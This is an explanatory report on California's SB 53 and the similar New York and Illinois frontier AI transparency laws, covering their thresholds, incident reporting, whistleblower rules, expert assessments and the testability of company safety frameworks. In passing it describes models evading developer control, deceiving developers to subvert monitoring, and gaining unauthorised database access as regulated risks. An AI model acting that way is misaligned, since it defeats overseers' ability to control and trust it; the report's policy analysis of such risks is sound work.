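# Will frontier AI transparency laws reduce catastrophic risk? Expert judgements and criticisms

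## What do frontier AI transparency laws require, and what are they meant to achieve?

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to disclose how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All of them respond to a worry that general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may come to help people make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or escape their developers' control. Developers know far more about these dangers than outsiders do, and before 2026 they could largely decide how much to publish.

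California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the main template for the other two laws and the only one of the three in force so far. It requires large developers to write and publish their own safety rules and then follow them. It sets no safety standard that a model must meet, and developers don't need a licence or approval to release one. Researchers, former officials, companies and campaigners disagree about whether this makes a disaster less likely, and several of their arguments depend on specific definitions or deadlines in the statute.

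### From a veto to a statute

SB 53 was a second attempt after SB 1047, a stricter bill that state senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes most of his veto message in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the successor bill. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it held large systems to strict standards whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting,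 and he wanted a law based on better evidence.

To get that evidence he turned to three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, on 17 June 2025. The report took no side on any particular bill. Its guiding principle was "trust but verify". Policy should draw on developers' expertise because they understand their technology best, but developers should disclose what they do and others should be able to check their claims. In support, the report cited tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies, which did not fully share what they knew about climate risks with policymakers. It stated that it was not accusing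 AI companies of the same motives.

They also had figures on how little developers were disclosing. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 14 major developers on what they make public. Their average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to address those risks.

Wiener's new bill was meant to turn the group's recommendations into law, but amendments narrowed it. According to the committee, those made up to September 2025 raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also moved risk assessments of unreleased models out of public view, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. The committee called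 the result a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, reports that he presented it at the signing as a blueprint for other states.

### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning, the extra training by which a developer adapts an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

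Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
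- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and cases where a model worked alongside other software but did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The statute also does not cover harms that build up one victim at a time, such as biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice from a chatbot, however large the total.

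### The duties, one by one

The law's central requirement is that large frontier developers, and only they, publish a frontier AI framework on their websites describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its plans for responding to incidents, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Another required topic is the developer's own use of a model, including for testing and research, whether or not it ever releases that model. This includes the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

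The statute specifies ten topics that a company must address, but the company decides what to say about them because it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high, or make little use of outside evaluators, and still cover all ten topics.

The framework has some force because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, so a company that breaks its own framework breaks state law. The company must review the framework once a year and may change it, even to weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

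Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model is deployed when it is made available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Smaller developers need only provide a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can include all this in a system card, the document of test results that many developers already release with a model.

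The public therefore gets summaries, which may be redacted. A developer may make redactions to both the framework and the transparency report that are needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

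Developers do not have to produce a transparency report for a model they use only internally, but the committee pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. Large frontier developers must therefore also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell OES in writing. The public does not see these summaries, because the statute exempts them from California's public records law and directs OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

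Incident reports also go to OES, and all frontier developers owe them, whatever their revenue. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
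- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that is reportable when no one has been harmed, so the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if no one is hurt. Members of the public may also file reports, though OES is only required to review those from developers. Individual reports stay confidential, but OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January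 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

SB 53 adds whistleblower protections at every frontier developer, but only for covered employees, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The act does not extend these protections to disclosures to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing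 evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The Attorney General will produce an anonymised annual summary of the whistleblower reports the office receives, also starting on 1 January 2027. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group if they report a violation of any state law, which under SB 53 includes a company's breach of its own framework.

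Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The prohibition applies to a company's statements generally, including those outside its required filings, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

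Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties over the publication, reporting and honesty duties. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was final. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after she and the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her as writing that the original lacked "adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original text with one close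 to SB 53. Illinois used the same template for SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws now share their core definitions and thresholds, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
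| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation; accounts differ on repeat violations | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
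| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 1 January 2028 |

New York's 72-hour deadline may be less of a tightening of California's 15 days than it looks, although Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as a marked departure. California's 15 days run from discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which Hochul started the 72 hours when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. A company that investigates for two weeks before making that determination could meet the New York deadline and still report no sooner than it would under California's law.

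New York differs more in who supervises. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, can write rules under the act, while OES in California can do little more than accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. But the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Sources differ on its fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, whereas Hochul's December 2025 announcement gave $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

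Illinois went furthest, requiring each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party for an annual audit of its compliance from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in the other two states. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the agency also receives regular summaries of risk from internal use. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

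The European Union's counterpart is its voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers also write frameworks and report on their models, but mainly to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public.

### What the disclosure is for

The California legislature's closing finding states its intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the sentence almost word for word. On this view, disclosure can lower the risk of a catastrophe only through what people do with the information, or through what companies do because they know others will have it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly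 call transparency an instrumental goal and warn that it often needs separate means of verification before it yields accountability.

The statute's findings, the committee's analysis and the working group's report give at least four different accounts of how the law might reduce catastrophic risk. They are worth considering separately, because the law could work in one of these ways but not in another.

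The simplest aim of these laws is to inform the public and the government. The California Legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. It therefore made the frameworks mandatory, with the same headings for every major developer. Bommasani and colleagues wanted much of the disclosure to be public because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and governments have few staff to look for it. They also expected the information to help officials decide whether to intervene further. For this to work, a competent outsider must be able to learn something from the documents about how dangerous a model is.

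A separate aim is to hold companies to their own promises, which could work even if outsiders learned little. Until 2026 a developer's safety policy was a voluntary commitment. Bommasani and colleagues observed that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol might violate no existing law, so an employee who reported it might have no legal protection. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring developers to comply with their frameworks and banning false statements. The working group also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that fall behind attract scrutiny because everyone can see and check each company's practices. But that argument was about practices that are "publicly disclosed and verified". SB 53 as signed requires disclosure but leaves most of the verification to whistleblowers, the Attorney General and any outside evaluators a developer chooses to let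 in.

The legislature also wanted early warning of "ongoing and emerging risks" so that authorities could respond, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a system that would catch potential harms before they became catastrophes. The approach follows aviation and medicine, where regulators collect reports of malfunctions and near misses and learn from the patterns. The list of incidents doesn't fit this purpose well, because three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. Most of the warning would have to come from reports of deceptive models, confidential summaries of internal risk, and employees.

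Finally, the laws are supposed to produce evidence for later rules. The working group took up what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act on thin evidence, their measures may turn out useless or unnecessary; if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late. A law that generates evidence lets them act in the meantime. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Annual summaries from OES and the Attorney General begin on the same date. The legislature also noted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and call for another law. Of the laws' purposes, this one requires the least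 of developers, who could supply useful information without changing what they do, but legislators would have to read that information and act on it before a catastrophe.

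## Who has judged the laws, and why do some expect them to work?

Opinions on SB 53 appear in policy reports, lobbying memos, opinion columns, conference remarks, podcasts and a university press release. None of these is a survey. People volunteered their views or gave them when a journalist asked, so counting verdicts for and against is a poor guide to what AI experts as a group believe. The arguments are more useful than the count because readers can check them against the statute and later events.

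Most of this opinion dates from autumn 2025, before developers had to give the state any documents, so those judgements are forecasts of how companies would respond, based on the text of the statute. Scott Wiener, the law's author, said at a Washington conference in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

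Later writers had more information to work with. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and covers developments up to June 2026. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, for the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), followed in October 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, gives California advice on how to put the law into practice.

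Some early commentary got the law wrong. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, wrote that incident reports would go to the authorities and then to the public, and that repeat offenders could face fines of up to $10 million. Neither claim is true of the signed statute, though an earlier draft included the $10 million figure.

### The voices and their interests

Many of the people who know the law best helped make it or have a stake in it. Wiener was running for Congress when he defended it. Scott Singer of Carnegie was a lead writer of the California Report, the source of the law's principles. He disclosed this in a note to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), one of the first detailed assessments of the law.

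Anthropic, which develops Claude, endorsed SB 53 while most other companies stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty's newsletter (2025). Anthropic had already published its own proposal for a transparency law, which CSIS notes was meant for legislators. The proposal covered only the largest developers and called for them to disclose their safety practices, much as SB 53 does.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Four weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, they argued that many state AI bills, including bills in California and New York, impose costs far beyond the state that outweigh the local benefits.

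Some of the people who designed or assessed this policy have also moved to companies that it binds or to the agency that administers it. According to the contributor list in Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has gone to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to OES, which receives the incident reports. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Stephen Clare now work for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The list states that they all did their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that anyone changed a conclusion to please a future employer.

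When Ball called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry" on the Lawfare podcast, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and was discussing SB 1047, not SB 53. He later ran AI policy in the Trump White House, and Project Liberty describes him as a key figure in the push for a moratorium on AI regulation. His approval of disclosure is stronger evidence than Anthropic's because it goes against his general view of regulation.

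Free-market groups don't agree with one another either. The Reason Foundation commentary *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors the law because it leaves room to experiment and still gives the state data on emerging risks. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and heavily burden companies.

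By contrast, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted much more than disclosure. So did Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University, in comments to Munoz (2025) for *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*.

| Voice | Role at the time | Date | Verdict |
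|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, on Lawfare | Research fellow, Mercatus Center | Before SB 53 | Disclosing safety plans is a good idea (on SB 1047) |
| Perault and Ramaswamy | Andreessen Horowitz, AI investor | September 2025 | Costs of such state bills outweigh local benefits |
| Anthropic, according to Project Liberty | Developer bound by the law | 2025 | Endorsed the bill |
| Gavin Newsom, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation | Governor who signed it | Autumn 2025 | "Does a little, not enough" |
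| Hamid Ekbia, in Munoz | Institute director, Syracuse University | October 2025 | Perhaps the best available; weak on accountability |
| Singer and Phillips-Robins | Carnegie fellows; Singer a lead writer of the California Report | October 2025 | A possible blueprint for generating evidence |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy group | November 2025 | Good first step, inadequate as a federal standard |
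| Scott Wiener, in Broadband Breakfast | Author of the law, candidate for Congress | February 2026 | Too soon to judge; would make a good national standard |
| Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, for CSIS | Former senior fellow; centre director | 2026 | Sensible baseline, not enough for the long term |
| John Bailey, for AEI | Report author | October 2026 | The right starting point |
| Singer, Ziosi and colleagues | Researchers at Carnegie and elsewhere | November 2026 | A critical first step, not the final chapter |

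The supporters in this table make modest claims. Most call the law a first step or a starting point, and several critics use almost the same words. The two groups disagree about how much good a first step does by itself and whether a second will follow.

### From disclosure to safer conduct

The argument that the laws will work has four steps. First, developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Second, outsiders examine the disclosures. Third, courts, customers, staff and legislators put pressure on developers whose practices look poor. Fourth, those developers become more careful. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

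Disclosure helps only if developers understand the dangers of their own models and write down something true and specific about them. SB 53 bans materially false statements, which partly addresses the need for truth, but it does much less to prevent vagueness. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, a company could publish a framework in which it effectively admits to doing almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. Supporters can fairly answer that such a document would help the company's critics, but that leaves the critics with the whole burden of pressing the company to do more. The R Street worry matters here too, because redacting details to keep them from attackers also leaves honest readers less to examine.

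Next, someone competent has to read the documents. People were doing this before the law existed. CSIS cite several groups that publicly grade AI companies, including SaferAI, which rated risk management as weak or very weak at every company it examined and gave the best of them 34%. The scores were taken at one point in time, so they can't show whether a bad grade led any company to improve, but they do show that weak practice can persist despite public criticism. For SB 53 to do better, the documents it makes companies publish must give graders new information, or someone with more power than the graders must act on them.

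Courts could use developers' disclosures in ordinary litigation as well as in suits by the Attorney General. Bommasani and colleagues expected a developer to become harder to sue if it had published good practices and outsiders had verified them, and easier to sue if its practices were suspect. This assumes that somebody does the verifying. It also assumes that a plaintiff can sue before a catastrophe, or that the fear of being sued afterwards is enough to change developers' behaviour.

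Customers are a less likely source of pressure, because avoiding an unsafe AI model doesn't protect them the way avoiding an unsafe car does. If the model helps someone start a pandemic, they are as exposed as everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues recognise this when they write that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. Some large customers may still want a supplier with a clean record, for reputation or insurance reasons, but that is a weaker motive than self-protection.

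Staff have better information than any of these groups. But Ekbia, as reported by Munoz, objects that the law relies on them too heavily, placing the burden on "individual whistleblowers and their acts of conscience" instead of making companies liable for failures. An employee has to notice the problem, believe it is serious enough to report, and accept the risk to their career.

Finally, for the laws to reduce risk, a company under pressure has to respond by taking more care, but it could instead promise less. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their promises but lets them weaken those promises, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer modest ones. The safeguards must also work, since an honest and careful developer could still fail to stop an attacker. CSIS cites a warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that sophisticated attackers can often get around current protections.

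The argument needs only one of these groups to exert real pressure: courts, customers, staff or legislators. But all of its other assumptions must hold. For example, if the documents were uninformative, every form of outside pressure would be weaker, though an employee with inside knowledge could still act.

### What the historical cases support

The California working group (Bommasani and colleagues) studied historical cases for evidence about how companies handle dangerous knowledge. It examined tobacco, energy and the early internet in some detail, and pesticides, building codes and seat belts more briefly. The group used the cases to draw lessons for AI policy in general, but they support the argument for disclosure less well than one might hope.

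The history of the tobacco and energy industries is a good argument against secrecy. Cigarette manufacturers confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In both industries, the people who knew most had a financial reason to keep quiet, and the working group argues that governments and consumers made worse decisions as a result. There is therefore solid precedent for the first assumption in the chain, that developers hold valuable information.

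It is less clear that compulsory disclosure would have changed much. In an early attempt, the United States required cigarette packets from 1966 to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies had lobbied for that line over a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weak federal rules also displaced stronger state ones. The working group concludes that the weak warning held back larger changes in smoking behaviour. Lawsuits eventually made the industry's own evidence public, and the 1998 settlement cost it an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. By then smoking had damaged public health for decades. An AI catastrophe might not give courts that long to respond.

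The internet is an even stronger counterexample to the view that information alone is enough, because the problem was public. In 1976 a computing journal published an article that counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 and warned that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the internet, released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris. Experts had read the public warnings, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and left the underlying weaknesses in place.

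Other regulations have succeeded. Regulators assess the toxicity of pesticides and fine people who misuse them. Building codes set the height of stairs. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and the national road safety agency estimates that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. In each case the state told companies or users what to do, rather than relying on published information alone.

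Six hand-picked cases can't settle whether disclosure laws work in general, and the working group warns against reading history too literally. AI also crosses borders, unlike a staircase. But the cases fit the group's conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check what companies claim. They support requiring disclosure, but don't give much reason to expect it to prevent a disaster unless someone has the power to act on it.

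### Did the companies already do all this?

Even if disclosure makes AI safer, only disclosure that would not have happened without SB 53 counts as a benefit of the law. Leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, sixteen months before California enacted SB 53. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including Seoul and SB 53, and found four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, to assess a model's risks, to reduce those risks, and to publish the framework, at least in redacted form. Many large developers had therefore already promised to do what SB 53 centrally requires.

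The resemblance arose because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, and the same ones advised legislators in California, New York and Brussels. Project Liberty reports that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, and it calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator".

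SB 53 goes further than the Seoul text by requiring incident reports and by protecting whistleblowers, whom the Seoul text doesn't mention. But the Seoul signatories pledged to withhold a model if its risks were unacceptable, and SB 53 contains no such duty. A developer can choose to include that pledge in its framework, and the law then makes it enforceable for as long as it stays there.

The main reply to the charge of redundancy is that companies can abandon a voluntary promise. Brookings, another Washington think tank, described the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that can be monitored and enforced. Bailey, for AEI, also credits the law with holding developers to safety commitments.

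The record of the voluntary period supports the case for legal requirements, because not every developer was already doing what a mandate would require. CSIS cites a public tracker of the Seoul promises that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

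This suggests that the law's direct effect differs from company to company. If a developer already tests its models and publishes the results, SB 53 mainly discourages it from stopping. How strongly it does so is less certain, because companies remain free to rewrite their frameworks. A competitor that published little now has to describe its risk assessments and their results, and can expect to be compared with the rest of the industry.

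Under SB 53, much still depends on the developer. In April 2026, three months after the law took effect, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of vetted organisations. Safety advocates want this kind of restraint, but CSIS point out that no authority could have compelled it, and that another company might have chosen differently for commercial reasons. They treat the case as an argument for a binding duty to withhold dangerous models, which SB 53 does not contain.

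### The evidence dilemma, and whether a second step follows

If the laws have only a modest direct effect on companies, much of the remaining case for them depends on legislators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasize this argument most. Like the California Report, they present disclosure as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, and they warn that premature rules could entrench policies that don't work.

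Bailey, writing for AEI, similarly argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because prescriptive rules can't keep up with AI. A legislature that wrote detailed safety tests into law in 2024 would have designed them for much weaker models than today's.

But the law mainly produces evidence, so it would be less useful if too little came in or if the technology moved faster than the reporting. The state's first annual summaries are not due until fifteen months after Newsom signed the bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that in the year since the law passed, once-hypothetical dangers have been documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the earlier Carnegie piece, Singer and Phillips-Robins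 warned that the high bar for reportable incidents might leave governments with less of the information they need to prevent future harm.

The law also provides for little checking, with no regular audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation fear that the state will catch only fairly egregious violations.

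The argument also depends on whether the law is state or federal. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out, as supporters of a national version tend not to, that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 as evidence arrives, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree that it needs changing. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, the country would have the first step but might wait a very long time for the next. Wiener told the conference that his law would make a good national standard, but he was defending it against an administration that wanted states to stop regulating AI altogether, and in that setting a weak national rule may look better than none.

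A modest law can also discourage stricter ones. In a November 2025 memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's original RAISE Act because it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A month later, Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed to a rewrite that dropped this prohibition. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which New York's bill and one in Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's version once California had settled on one that industry could accept. Researchers can't test whether New York would have kept the prohibition without SB 53, and its bill faced fierce opposition in any case. Still, anyone who credits SB 53 with spreading disclosure to other states should also consider the stricter rule that New York gave up. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute asked that such laws become a beginning "rather than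 a ceiling".

SB 53 has not so far stopped California from going further. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough", and in 2026 he signed two more bills that set up standards and a state registry for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Then, on 18 November, the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation that include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

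Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed nearly the same gaps a year earlier. It is hard to attribute the change to evidence gathered under SB 53, because the first annual summaries were still six weeks away. OES may have shared individual reports with the governor in confidence, but the year's publicly known incidents could have prompted the change even without the law.

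## Do the published documents show whether a model is safe?

Many critics doubt that outsiders can learn from the published documents how dangerous a model is, and argue that disclosure is not the same as safety. A framework may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has followed it. If it is precise, outsiders may still be unable to check whether it is true. Even a precise and true framework may describe inadequate protection.

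Better drafting can fix vagueness, and giving outside experts access can help with claims that only the company can now check. But a company can meet SB 53's requirements by honestly publishing an inadequate plan and following it.

### Testing one promise

A single clause can have all three problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary document in which the company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises several safeguards, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The classifiers are AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

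Showing a breach would require running the original and current filters against the same large set of attacks and finding that the current ones block fewer dangerous answers. Anyone with an account can attack the current filters, but only Anthropic can supply the original ones for comparison. A successful attack proves little by itself, because attackers improve and the same attack might have beaten the original filters too.

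The clause also doesn't define "robust", so it's unclear whether new filters that stopped more amateurs but fewer experts would keep the promise. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters, so an outsider who came across a dangerous answer would need to know whether the user who received it had an exemption. A researcher who got weapons instructions out of the model could hardly publish them as proof.

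If Anthropic allowed the comparison and passed, the public would know that the filters were no worse than the first ones, but not whether the first ones were good enough. Anthropic expects to meet its own standard for adequate protection against this threat, but says it can't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. Nothing here suggests that the company has broken its promise, but an outsider would see much the same thing if it had.

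Other promises in the policy are easier to check, but they mostly concern paperwork.

| Promise in version 3.0 | What would show a breach | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models, every three to six months | More than six months without a report | Yes |
| Publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect | A later publication date | Yes |
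| Keep filters at least as robust as the first ones | The new filters failing more often against the same attacks | No |
| Delay a highly capable model while Anthropic has a clear lead and no strong argument that it is safe | Proof that Anthropic believed it had the lead and carried on | Only with inside information |

Unclear wording matters more once a promise is legally binding. It was central to the first alleged breach of SB 53, which concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

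### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed study of this question is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, one of the groups that publicly grade AI companies. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

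Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where this combined score was 75% and the median 20%. In risk analysis the combined score was only 39%, perhaps because the science is immature.

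The frameworks' main weaknesses make them hard to test. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also reserved discretion over the largest decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider pausing can continue development without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own risk management than for outsiders who want to hold it to account.

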